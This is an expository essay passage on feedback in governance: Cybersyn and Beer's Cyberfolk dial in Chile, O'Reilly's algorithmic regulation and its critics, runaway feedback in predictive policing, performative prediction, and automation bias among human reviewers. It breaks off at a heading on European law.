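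The plans called for workers to help engineers model their own plants, and for each nationalised factory to have a simple operations room with blackboards instead of screens. Medina reports that Beer insisted nobody could model a plant better than the people who worked there. Helping to model their plants would have let workers choose what the sensors in the control loop measured, as well as supply the readings. With their own operations rooms, they might also have corrected some decisions.

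Medina found that Cybersyn's engineers had explicit instructions to work with the workers' committees but often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. The team drew up training programmes that never got far, and most workers did not know that the project existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for Cybersyn, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by its central idea. He thought managers accepted the work as long as it helped them manage more effectively in the traditional way.

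Metaphorum disagrees, and describes a massive training programme in which workers and managers together chose what to measure. It accuses Medina of missing the self-government central to the design. But Medina describes those ideals at length. She argues that practice did not match them, citing letters and interviews with people who did the work, while Metaphorum offers no comparable evidence.

Workers could take an interest in Cybersyn's tools when their manager wanted them to, as happened at MADEMSA, a factory that made electrical appliances. Employees there used the production figures to work out bonuses and to encourage collective output. Their manager, Raimundo Beca, also headed the national computer company. After he left, the factory stopped work on Cybersyn, and the workers, whose access had depended on him, had no power to keep it.

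Beer became more insistent about the role of workers as the project went on, and proposed that they control the use of the system. He separately planned meters that households could use to register approval or displeasure. Some of his Chilean colleagues thought such ideas were politically unrealistic and preferred to get the existing parts of the system working.

### After the coup

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew his government, and he died that day. Members of the team left CORFO's offices carrying project documents. Metaphorum says the new regime destroyed everything at once, but according to Medina, the officers first tried several times to understand the system and dismantled the room when they failed.

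Espejo still believes that if the coup had failed, and if the people and the government had supported Beer's vision, Chile would have become fairer and more cohesive after several years of painful learning. Shalizi thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering dashboard, a display of indicators with alerts, whose politics would have depended on who saw it and who could act on it. Shalizi's guess is safer because it assumes only that the team would have finished its work, while Espejo's also assumes that the country would have changed its habits, which the record of 1972 and 1973 gives little reason to expect.

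Cybersyn's record is short and comes from a government that was struggling to survive. An engineer who ignored the workers' committee in a month of shortages might have returned to it in a calmer year. A faster computer might have made the warnings useful enough for managers to care about them, and officials under less pressure might have waited for the managers' deadlines to pass before stepping in. Those officials might equally have grown used to seeing everything at once. No one can know whether managers would have kept reporting honest figures once their jobs depended on the figures, because Cybersyn never became important enough to give them much reason to lie.

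## Beer's plan for continuous public feedback, 1972 to 1973

Cybersyn collected data from factories but gave the government no way to learn what people at home thought of its decisions. In 1972 Beer began designing another system, Project Cyberfolk, for that purpose.

Each home or meeting hall that took part would have an algedonic meter, a dial that people turned to show how contented they were. Beer took the name from the alarm signals in his model of organisations. According to Evgeny Morozov's *New Yorker* article *The Planning Machine* (2014), the signals would have travelled over the existing television networks. Suppose a minister announces on television a plan to build flats. Viewers turn their dials as they listen, and the network adds the settings together. The total appears in front of the minister and on everybody's screen at the same moment, so viewers can tell if the minister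 overstates public support.

The adding would not even need a computer. Suppose each dial sets a voltage $v_i$ and connects to a shared wire through a resistor of the same size $R$. If the meter on the wire draws almost no current, the currents flowing into the wire from the $N$ dials must sum to zero, which fixes the wire's voltage $V$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{v_i - V}{R} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i.$$

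The meter therefore shows the average of all the settings.

### What Beer built

In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina describes a handwritten report in which Beer explained how to build a series of these meters. Morozov says that Beer built the device, but he too describes the network as a plan. He adds that one wall of Cybersyn's operations room was reserved for Cyberfolk, although Beer did not mention this when he described the room in his February 1973 lecture. Beer had prototype dials at most, and the national network was never built. Since no Chilean minister was ever shown a live total, Cyberfolk can be judged only on its design.

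### Why he wanted it

Beer thought elections were too rare. Chile chose a president every six years, and in 1970 there were three candidates, so a vote carried at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, and the next was due in 1976. A dial with ten distinguishable positions can carry up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, per reading, and people can send a new reading every evening. Beer made the general point in the Massey Lectures, six half-hour talks on Canadian radio in November 1973, which became the book *Designing Freedom*. A review in shiftN's *Systems Library* (2019) quotes his complaint that an occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier". He also worried about delay, and suggested in *Brain of the Firm* that institutions might now take longer to respond to a new technology than the next one takes to arrive.

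Opinion polls are more frequent than elections, but respondents can answer only the questions the pollster chose. A poll on whether to build new flats in the north or the south of a city will not reveal that most people wanted the old ones repaired. Officials also provide information, but they filter out bad news. If each of four levels of officials passes on half the complaints it receives, the minister hears one in sixteen. People can use the dial without being asked a question, and their responses bypass the officials.

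Allende's remark about the top of Beer's model, "at last, the people", fits this plan well, since only the people could tell him between elections whether they still liked what he was doing. But Beer is the only source for the remark, and he sometimes described Chile too favorably. In a passage of the lectures that shiftN quotes, he recalled that workers could sit with their ministers in the operations room and watch its animated screens, although the prototype had only slides.

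### What an average hides

Imagine three towns of 1,000 people, with dials that run from 0 to 10.

| Town | Settings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone at 5 | 5 |
| B | 500 people at 0, 500 at 10 | 5 |
| C | 100 people at 0.5, 900 at 5.5 | 5 |

People in Town A are lukewarm, people in Town B are bitterly divided, and a minority in Town C is miserable. A minister who sees only the average would treat all three towns alike.

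This fault is easy to fix. Each dial could be a switch that connects the home to one of ten shared wires, so that the reading on each wire gives the proportion of people at that position. The television could then show these proportions as a bar chart. The settings of a thousand ten-position dials contain up to 3,300 bits of information. The bar chart can carry up to 71 bits, compared with 13 for the total of the settings, which can take only about 9,000 values.

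A bar chart would not stop people from exaggerating. Someone who wants to raise the average from 5 to 6 does best by turning the dial all the way to 10. Using the median, the setting with half the people above it and half below, would remove most of the temptation, because a person who is already above the median cannot raise it by going higher. A setting of 5 may also be a complaint from one person and high praise from another, so a minister can learn more from a fall from 7 to 4 in one town than from a comparison between two towns.

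It is harder to find out why people are unhappy. A tenant with a leaking ceiling and a landlord who has lost a month's rent may both set their dials to 2, just as a low rating for a chatbot's answer may mean that it was false or merely rude. Beer could reply that pain is useful even without an explanation because it makes us look for the cause, but a minister would not know where to start looking if the mood of a whole country fell. A factory manager has a starting point because each alarm concerns a particular measurement at a particular plant.

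Asking people for their reasons would be worthwhile, but it would only partly solve the problem. A second dial with ten possible reasons would raise the limit to 6.6 bits, but whoever chose the reasons would have much the same power as the pollster. If people wrote their reasons in their own words, a million comments would take over 33,000 hours to read at two minutes each, and the officials who summarised them for the minister could filter out the bad news again. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would take only 33 hours and would pick up the common complaints, though it would probably miss a problem that affected one village.

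### The choice of broadcast

People use the dial to respond to whatever is broadcast, so a government can get a better reading by choosing what to show. It can put its most popular policy on television and keep quiet about the others. It can also announce a pension increase and the dismissal of a judge in the same speech, then treat the approval as support for both. Neither a bar chart nor anonymity would help. Asking for reasons would help a little, since some people might mention the judge. The real remedy is to give the opposition and ordinary citizens the right to choose some of the broadcasts, which is a change to the rules of television and has little to do with the dial.

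The alternative is to let people turn their dials whenever they like, without a broadcast. The government would then no longer choose the question, but nobody would know what people were responding to. A low reading on a Tuesday evening might be about bread prices or a football match.

Viewers of a live broadcast also have no results to judge yet. If the minister promises to build flats, viewers may turn their dials up at once, even though no tenant will move in for two years and construction may never start. A minister who relied on these readings would learn only which announcements people enjoy. Readings collected over the following years would reflect the results, but so much else would have changed by then that nobody could attribute a rise to the flats.

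### Watching the total together

Showing everyone the total keeps the minister honest, but it may also change the readings. Suppose the average would be $m$ if nobody could see it, and that people then shift their own dials by a fraction $c$ of the gap between the displayed average and 5. Each new average is

$$x_{n+1} = m + c\,(x_n - 5).$$

If $m$ is 4 and $c$ is one half, the average falls from 4 to 3.5, then to 3.25, and settles at 3. The dials then show twice as much discontent as people began with. If $c$ is 1 or more, the average keeps falling until the dials reach the end of their range. This is positive feedback, and it can just as easily make people look more pleased with a policy.

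Nobody knows how large $c$ would have been in Chile, but a simple fix is to hide the total until the broadcast ends and everyone has finished. The minister would be unable to respond during the speech, though that may not matter much.

### The unhappy district

A government that could see who was unhappy might punish them. The shared wire gives individuals some protection, because the meter shows only an average, but the protection is not complete. If 1,000 homes have an average of 5.000 and an engineer disconnects one of them, the average might rise to 5.003. The missing home's setting was then

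$$1{,}000 \times 5.000 - 999 \times 5.003 \approx 2.$$

This works only if the meter is very precise and nobody else touches a dial in the meantime. An independent body that controlled the wiring could make it even harder. In a meeting hall, though, people can see which way their neighbours turn their dials, so each person would need a screen, as in a polling booth.

Keeping individuals anonymous does not protect a district. If one part of a city has had no water for a week, the government needs to know which part in order to send help. A hostile government could use the same reading to decide where to send the police. Leaving locations out of the data removes this danger but also makes the data much less useful. The risk depends on who receives the district figures and whether a court or an election can restrain those recipients, so no change to the dial can solve the problem.

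### The model of the public

Beer acknowledged this danger in the Massey Lectures, where he discussed the risk of putting a "model of the public" in a computer. Such a model is a stored description of people that lets its owner predict how they will respond. In a passage that shiftN quotes, he warned that "the return loop might be misused by a despotic government or an unscrupulous management". He thought the risk was worth taking because he believed no regulator could work unless it contained a model of whatever it regulated. That is the popular reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem, which proves much less. A government can respond to a district's complaint about water without a computer that predicts the district's behaviour.

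Beer also found it less alarming for an elected government to build such a model openly, with legal safeguards, than for private companies to build one secretly. But he gave the lectures two months after the armed forces overthrew Allende. If Cyberfolk had been working on 11 September 1973, the officers would have taken over the network along with the rest of the state, and any stored readings would have shown them which districts had been happiest with Allende. Deleting the readings every night would have prevented that, but it would not have protected people from new readings taken under the new regime. Anyone who understood this risk would have set the dial to a safe 8, whatever they felt.

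Beer's worry about private companies is still relevant. Munger (2023), in *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer*, quotes his complaint that publishers were storing information on people's interests and linking it with mail-order schemes, credit systems and advertising. Beer imagined a home terminal that would let people look things up, play music and play chess at a distance, and would obey the instruction "don't tell anyone else unless I say so". Munger takes this instruction to rule out even anonymous totals. If he is right, it is hard to reconcile with Cyberfolk, which produces only an anonymous total. Beer could answer that someone who turns a dial has chosen to speak. That answer holds only while people are free to leave the dial alone, and they would not be if officials began to ask why a home had sent no readings.

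The lectures contain a better standard for judging the dial. Beer argued that nobody can take in all the world's complexity, so someone has to decide what to leave out. According to shiftN, he wanted citizens to make that decision through democratic consultation, locally where possible. But Beer himself decided that Cyberfolk would leave out everything except contentment. His reasons were philosophical. As Red Wedge explains, he followed Aristotle in treating happiness as the purpose of civilisation. Even so, a Chilean who cared more about land reform or the independence of the courts than about feeling content had no way to show that on the dial. Letting each town decide what its dials should measure would have been truer to the lectures, but it would have made the readings hard to add up.

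Morozov calls Cyberfolk ambitious and notes that it would have measured only raw pleasure or pain. Medina presents it as a new way for people to communicate their feelings directly to the government. She is more critical of the "Liberty Machine", Beer's earlier plan for a government in which offices share information and act on it at once. She finds it unclear how he distinguished bureaucracy from the checks and balances that slow a government down but prevent abuse. The same doubt applies to Cyberfolk. If a court stopped the minister from evicting an unpopular minority to make room for the flats, the dial readings might well fall, and a minister who trusted them would conclude that the court was at fault.

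## Algorithmic regulation and decisions that change their own data, 2011 to 2026

Forty years after Beer designed Cyberfolk, the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments regulate by feedback, though he did not mention cybernetics. His essay *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* appeared in Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013), a collection on the use of public data. O'Reilly complained that governments pile up rules and seldom check whether they work. Honolulu's former chief information officer told him that colleagues had once blocked a change because it was "against the law", but learned when he asked to see it that the supposed law was a policy somebody had introduced twenty years earlier.

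### O'Reilly's four requirements

O'Reilly argued that autopilots, spam filters and credit card fraud checks share four features: an understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether the system is achieving it, an algorithm that makes adjustments as new data arrive, and periodic checks of whether the algorithm is correct. The first three are the goal, sensor and correction of an ordinary control loop. The periodic checks add a slower loop around it, in which people can replace the rule for making corrections.

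He wanted laws to specify goals, rights and limits, and regulators to revise the detailed rules as readily as programmers revise code. A speed limit could then change with traffic and weather, since slowing cars is only a means of making roads safe. His best example of a public body that already worked this way was a central bank.

Simple arithmetic would sometimes be enough to evaluate a government program. O'Reilly heard of a government job-search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year and had "a couple of hundred" users, or about $25,000 per user. He asked a senior official whether anyone routinely calculated the cost per user, and the official said it would be a good idea.

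Some of O'Reilly's other examples are less convincing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, uses an algorithm to flag hedge funds that far outperform similar funds, then investigates each case at length. O'Reilly preferred Google's method of quickly changing its rules when it detects a new kind of spam. But an investigation also gives an honest fund manager time to answer, and the owner of a website that Google mistakes for spam may never get that chance.

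O'Reilly also thought that passengers' ratings did more to improve taxi rides than any amount of government regulation. A company can use ratings to identify rude drivers, but the ratings don't cover people whom drivers refused to pick up, because only passengers can rate a ride.

He admitted that officials might find new uses for data they had collected for one purpose, and that tracking a car's speed means tracking its location. He recommended strict limits on reuse, data that outsiders could audit, and regular tests of whether a system was still meeting its original goal.

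### Symptoms, causes and disputed goals

Evgeny Morozov attacked the proposal in *The rise of data and the death of politics* (2014). He pointed out that it relied on an old principle of Ashby's, that a system which monitors itself and reorganises when necessary does not need a rule for every disturbance. Following the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, he argued that governments were giving up on causes, which are difficult and expensive to deal with, and managing effects instead. One of his examples was the *redditometro*, an Italian tool that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It might catch a shopkeeper who hides his takings, but not the very rich families who use offshore schemes or write tax exemptions into the law.

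Managing a problem's effects without knowing its causes is sometimes good enough. In *The Planning Machine*, Morozov describes how a city like New York can decide which buildings to inspect for fire risk by looking for illegal conversions and unpaid property taxes. Michael Flowers, the city's former chief analytics officer, said he cared about causation only "as it speaks to action". An inspector who clears a blocked fire exit does some good, whatever the reason it was blocked. But the city cannot learn from a list of dangerous buildings whether cheaper housing would reduce illegal conversions, and without knowing that, it may have to keep inspecting indefinitely.

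Morozov's criticism was stronger on the question of goals. Almost nobody wants spam, so a spam filter easily meets O'Reilly's first requirement. Nearly everybody wants good health care too, but people disagree about who should provide it and what they would give up for it. Morozov thought O'Reilly treated such conflicts as problems that more data would solve, and called the result "politics without politics". The blogger Tim McCormick similarly asked O'Reilly in February 2014 whether competing values make a "deep understanding of the desired outcome" impossible for some problems. Even a central bank faces such a conflict when it chooses the weights in Taylor's rule.

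Karen Yeung, in *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), defined the idea more carefully as managing risk or altering behaviour by continually collecting data from the regulated activity and computing new knowledge from them. She classified such systems into eight forms, based on a choice between two options at each of three stages.

| Stage | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixed: a posted speed limit | Adaptive: a limit that changes with the traffic |
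| Monitoring | Past conduct: a camera records a speeding car | Prediction: software forecasts who will speed |
| Enforcement | Automatic: a computer issues the fine | Advisory: an officer receives a list to check |

Yeung was concerned about the legitimacy of these systems, which depends partly on which options are combined. A driver fined automatically on a road with a fixed limit can look at the sign and dispute the camera's reading. If the limit changes every minute, she also needs a record of what it was when she passed. If the police stop her because software predicts that she will speed, she has no offence to dispute.

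Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015) drew five lessons from Cybersyn for this debate: the state matters, older technologies have value, privacy protection prevents abuse and preserves freedom, algorithms should be transparent, and designers should consider a technology together with its social setting instead of looking for a technical fix. The telex network is good evidence for the value of older technology, and the appliance workers at MADEMSA show why the social setting matters. The lesson about privacy depends more on what might have happened later, and Medina acknowledged that parts of her argument were speculative because the coup ended the project so early.

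### Patrols that follow their own records

O'Reilly's second requirement, real-time measurement, can fail even when everyone agrees on the goal. A thermometer takes a reading whether the furnace is on or off, but a building inspector learns only about the buildings he visits, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The inspector's and the bank's decisions determine which data they get, and those data then shape their next decisions.

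Software that tells the police where to patrol has this problem. PredPol, a well-known American program, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. It forecasts the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and each incident on record, at time $t_i$, adds an amount that fades as time passes. Since the program uses only recorded incidents, it cannot distinguish an area with little crime from an area where nobody recorded it.

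*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces predictive policing to a model with one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to its recorded crimes. With 30 records from A and 10 from B, the officer goes to A with probability 3/4. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record. This is equivalent to drawing a ball from an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district, then putting it back and adding another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

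Suppose that a visit to either district uncovers a crime one time in ten, and that each district starts with one crime on record. The next crime is equally likely to come from either. If it comes from A, the record stands at 2 to 1, and the one after that will come from A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first three new crimes all come from A is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

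If the officer tossed a coin every morning to choose where to go, the chance of finding the first three crimes in A would be 1/8. After three crimes in A, the record stands at 4 to 1 and the officer spends 80% of days there. The next table shows what can happen by the time the officer has found ten new crimes.

| New crimes from district A, out of ten | Patrols follow the record | Patrols follow a coin toss |
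|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 18% | 1% |
| 2 or 3 | 18% | 16% |
| 4 to 6 | 27% | 66% |
| 7 or 8 | 18% | 16% |
| 9 or 10 | 18% | 1% |

When patrols follow the record, there is a 36% chance that at least nine of the ten crimes come from the same district, even though both have the same crime rate. Later visits don't reliably correct the imbalance. As records accumulate, each new one changes the proportions less, so the officer's division of time settles wherever early luck pushed it, and the officer never learns that the districts are alike. If each district starts with one record, every possible final division is equally likely. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because of past policing, A's final share will probably be within about five points of 60%.

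If the crime rates differ at all, the theory predicts that the officer will eventually spend every day in the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts, A and B, with rates of 10% and 11%. An officer who divides the time equally between them gets 52.4% of new records from B. This leads to more visits to B, which increase B's share of new records further.

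But runaway growth is very slow in this model. B's records grow in proportion to A's records raised to the power 1.1, so, leaving chance aside, B's share of patrols cannot rise from 50% to 90% until A's records have multiplied by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. For districts this similar, luck and old records matter much more than runaway growth. Deleting records speeds up the process enormously. If each record has a 1% chance of deletion every day, the same rise takes between six and seven years. This matters for real software because PredPol learns from a limited window of recent data.

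Residents also report crimes, and their reports come from both districts wherever the officer is. If the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, it sends 53.6% of patrols to B, according to a formula that Ensign and colleagues derived, which is close to the correct 52.4%. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, it sends 73% to the worse district, where 67% would be correct. Reports therefore stop the feedback from running away, but the software still exaggerates the difference between the districts. This result assumes that residents of both districts report crimes equally readily, which may not be true if people in one district distrust the police more.

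### A correction and its assumptions

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from the district that police visit more often. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and police make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, finding 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software keeps each record from A with probability 10% and each from B with probability 90%. On average, that leaves nine records from each district, which matches the equal crime rates.

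In general, if the officer visits A with probability $x$, the software keeps records in the ratio

$$x\lambda_A(1-x) : (1-x)\lambda_B x = \lambda_A : \lambda_B.$$

The number of visits cancels out. A police force could apply this filter without access to the vendor's code, because the filter changes only the input data. But it wastes data, discarding 82 of the 100 records in the example. The force could instead keep every record and give each a weight inversely proportional to the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do. Both methods need some visits to each district and an accurate figure for how likely those visits were.

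The correction also adjusts only for how often officers visit each area, and assumes that they find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose A and B have the same underlying crime rate, but officers in A search twice as many people and therefore find crime on 20% of visits, compared with 10% in B. The filter then keeps twice as many records from A as from B, and A gets two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely.

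Two other simplifications matter for policy. In the model, patrols have no effect on the amount of crime, so they do not deter it. Ensign and colleagues also set the goal of giving each district a share of the police equal to its share of crime, and they defend this goal with a case in which there are exactly enough officers to stop every crime. Residents of a heavily patrolled district might instead prefer fewer patrols and better street lighting.

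### The Oakland simulations

The urn model built on an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Lum and Isaac tested how PredPol's published algorithm would behave in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys estimate drug use independently of the police. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid by combining a 2011 national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. They then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have selected each square for extra patrols.

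Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group.

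Those figures show that the algorithm reproduces an imbalance already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac reran the simulation with 20% more crimes observed in each targeted square. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those squares. Because the 20% was an assumption, the result shows what would happen if officers found more crime wherever they spent more time, but not how much more they would find.

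Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Her better answer was that the feedback result does not depend on where the drug users are. If extra patrols find extra crime, the records become unrepresentative even if they were accurate to begin with.

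Another objection was that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum had a good reason for choosing drugs, but the choice probably makes the loop look stronger than it would be for burglary, because burglary victims often call the police and drug users seldom report themselves. Lum's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), makes clear that the exercise was also hypothetical.

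Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model on the same Oakland data, using the two districts with the most recorded incidents and a third chosen at random.

| District | Incidents on record at the start | Estimated drug incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random choice | 7 | 2.36 |

The first district had 87 times as many records as the third but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. When the simulated officers relied only on crimes they discovered, all the patrols ended up in the first district, whether it was compared with the second or the third. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% against the second and 61.0% against the third, and the correction brought the patrols close to both figures. With PredPol's algorithm, the results fluctuated wildly over 300 simulated years. With the correction, they varied around the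 correct shares but were still noisy.

### Evidence from police forces

The Markup (2021), an American news site that investigates technology, reported that independent tests of predictive policing were rare because vendors had not released their raw data. It analysed predictions that PredPol had made for real police forces and found that the predictions disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This agrees with the first part of Lum and Isaac's study but does not establish a feedback loop, because predictions could stay concentrated in the same neighbourhoods for years without the concentration increasing.

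A randomised trial in Los Angeles, whose researchers included PredPol's founders, gave a more reassuring result. Officers followed predictions from the software on some days and from the department's analysts on others, and the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. But the analysts presumably relied on much the same crime records, and arrests from both kinds of day went into the department's files. Comparing the two could therefore have failed to reveal a bias they shared, or a feedback loop that built up slowly across both.

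These deployments support the claim that patrol software reproduces the pattern of past policing, but give much less support to the claim that the pattern gets steadily worse. A police force could test the second claim directly by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places and comparing what they found with the forecasts. The random patrols would also provide the visits to neglected districts that the correction needs.

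### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the record of crime but not crime itself. Other forecasts change the outcome they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call these forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A program that learns from data normally looks for the model with the smallest average error, or loss, on a fixed set of cases. If the model affects the cases, that set is the wrong one to use. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss on a case $Z$. The performative risk is

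$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

the average loss on the data that the deployed model itself brings about.

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining, or refitting the model to recent cases. Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default if it expected none to, and each percentage point on its forecast adds half a point to the default rate because the bank charges more interest. If the bank forecasts 10%, 15% default. It retrains and forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. The forecast keeps rising by smaller steps until it settles at 20%, where it matches the actual default rate. If each point on the forecast added 1.2 points to defaults, successive forecasts would be 10%, 22%, 36% and 54%, and would keep rising until everyone defaulted.

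Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining settles:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The number $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so when $\gamma$ is large, the best model is clear from the data. The number $\beta$ is a maximum for how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which must be below 1 to guarantee that the distance shrinks. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so retraining settles if each point on the forecast adds less than one point to defaults.

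Without this condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic app forecasts a jam on a road, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. After retraining on that outcome, the app forecasts a clear road, and the drivers come back and cause a jam. If the app is always retrained on the latest outcome, its forecast alternates forever. A bank or an app developer seldom knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, because they can learn how people respond to a different model only by using one.

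### A stable forecast can be a bad one

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The bank's 20% forecast is stable, and it matches the actual default rate. Yet only 10% of borrowers would have defaulted if the bank had expected no defaults, so the bank's response to its forecast accounts for half of the defaults.

A forecast of zero has a lower performative risk than the stable forecast of 20%. The expected squared error of a forecast $p$ is $0.1 + 0.3p$, which is 0.10 at zero and 0.16 at 20%. The zero forecast is wrong, since 10% of borrowers still default, but it causes fewer defaults, which makes its expected error smaller. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) states that, in general, the risk of the best model is never higher than that of a stable one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions,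 the two models are close together when people respond only weakly to predictions.

Minimising performative risk can also be harmful. Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example also works with two groups of borrowers. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecasts are that 75% of one group and 25% of the other will default, and both come true. The forecasts with the lowest performative risk are 83% and 17%, and the actual rates are then 77% and 23%. Exaggerating the forecasts reduces prediction error because it pushes the groups further apart, and people who are nearly certain to default, or nearly certain not to, are easier to predict. Dubarle's governing machine also depended on a predictable public, but here nobody needs to intend that result, because it follows from choosing to minimise prediction error.

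Later work has made the theory easier to apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that people respond to a network's predictions rather than its internal parameters. This is more realistic because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds a comparison with having no system at all, which the original framework left out. Suppose a hospital's software warns nurses about patients who are likely to get worse, and the nurses save many of them. Software retrained on the results might rate such patients as safe and stop warning nurses about them. Forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the warning avoids this problem. Such a forecast can be stable under retraining, but it does not minimise performative risk and will look too pessimistic whenever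 the nurses succeed.

The theory still explains little about why people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response and does not model what people want. Performative prediction therefore cannot distinguish a borrower who has paid off a debt from one who has hidden it, the kind of difference Lucas thought policymakers had to understand. The original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails for police records, because the effect of a patrol plan depends on what the files already contain.

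Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate how borrowers would change their details in response. The test therefore did not measure how strongly real borrowers react.

Google Flu Trends is an example of a company's software affecting its own data. The service estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, and from 2011 to 2014 it consistently predicted too many cases. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's recommendation system, which had begun to suggest flu searches to people who did not have the flu. This was not a complete loop, because the flu estimates did not cause those suggestions. Retraining on the same searches could not have revealed the mistake, which was discovered because doctors and laboratories were counting flu cases separately.

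## Human reviewers of automated decisions, 1983 to 2026

Someone who supervises a machine has usually stopped doing the work it took over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this can make supervision harder than the original job. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to an operator.

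The operator mostly watches, and takes over when something fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. A novice makes the output swing around the target, much as the benefits manager did with the month-old count. Without practice, people lose their feel for gain and timing in particular, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. The process is also likely to be behaving strangely when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned how.

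Watching is difficult too, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge called judging those decisions "an impossible task" for the operator.

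To keep operators in practice, she suggested a short period of manual control on every shift or time on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Officials who review benefit claims have an easier job in one respect, because most claims can wait a few hours. But they still need to know how to decide a claim without the software, and they have to spot the occasional wrong answer among hundreds of right ones.

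### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine a case less carefully as a result. People may miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

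Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for this and for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, by asking people to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

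The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither bias. They suggested that a recent scandal had made officials more careful. The authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The Dutch results conflict with the mammogram study less than they seem to, because they compare how officials respond to an algorithm and to a human adviser, and people may defer too much to both.

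### What European law requires

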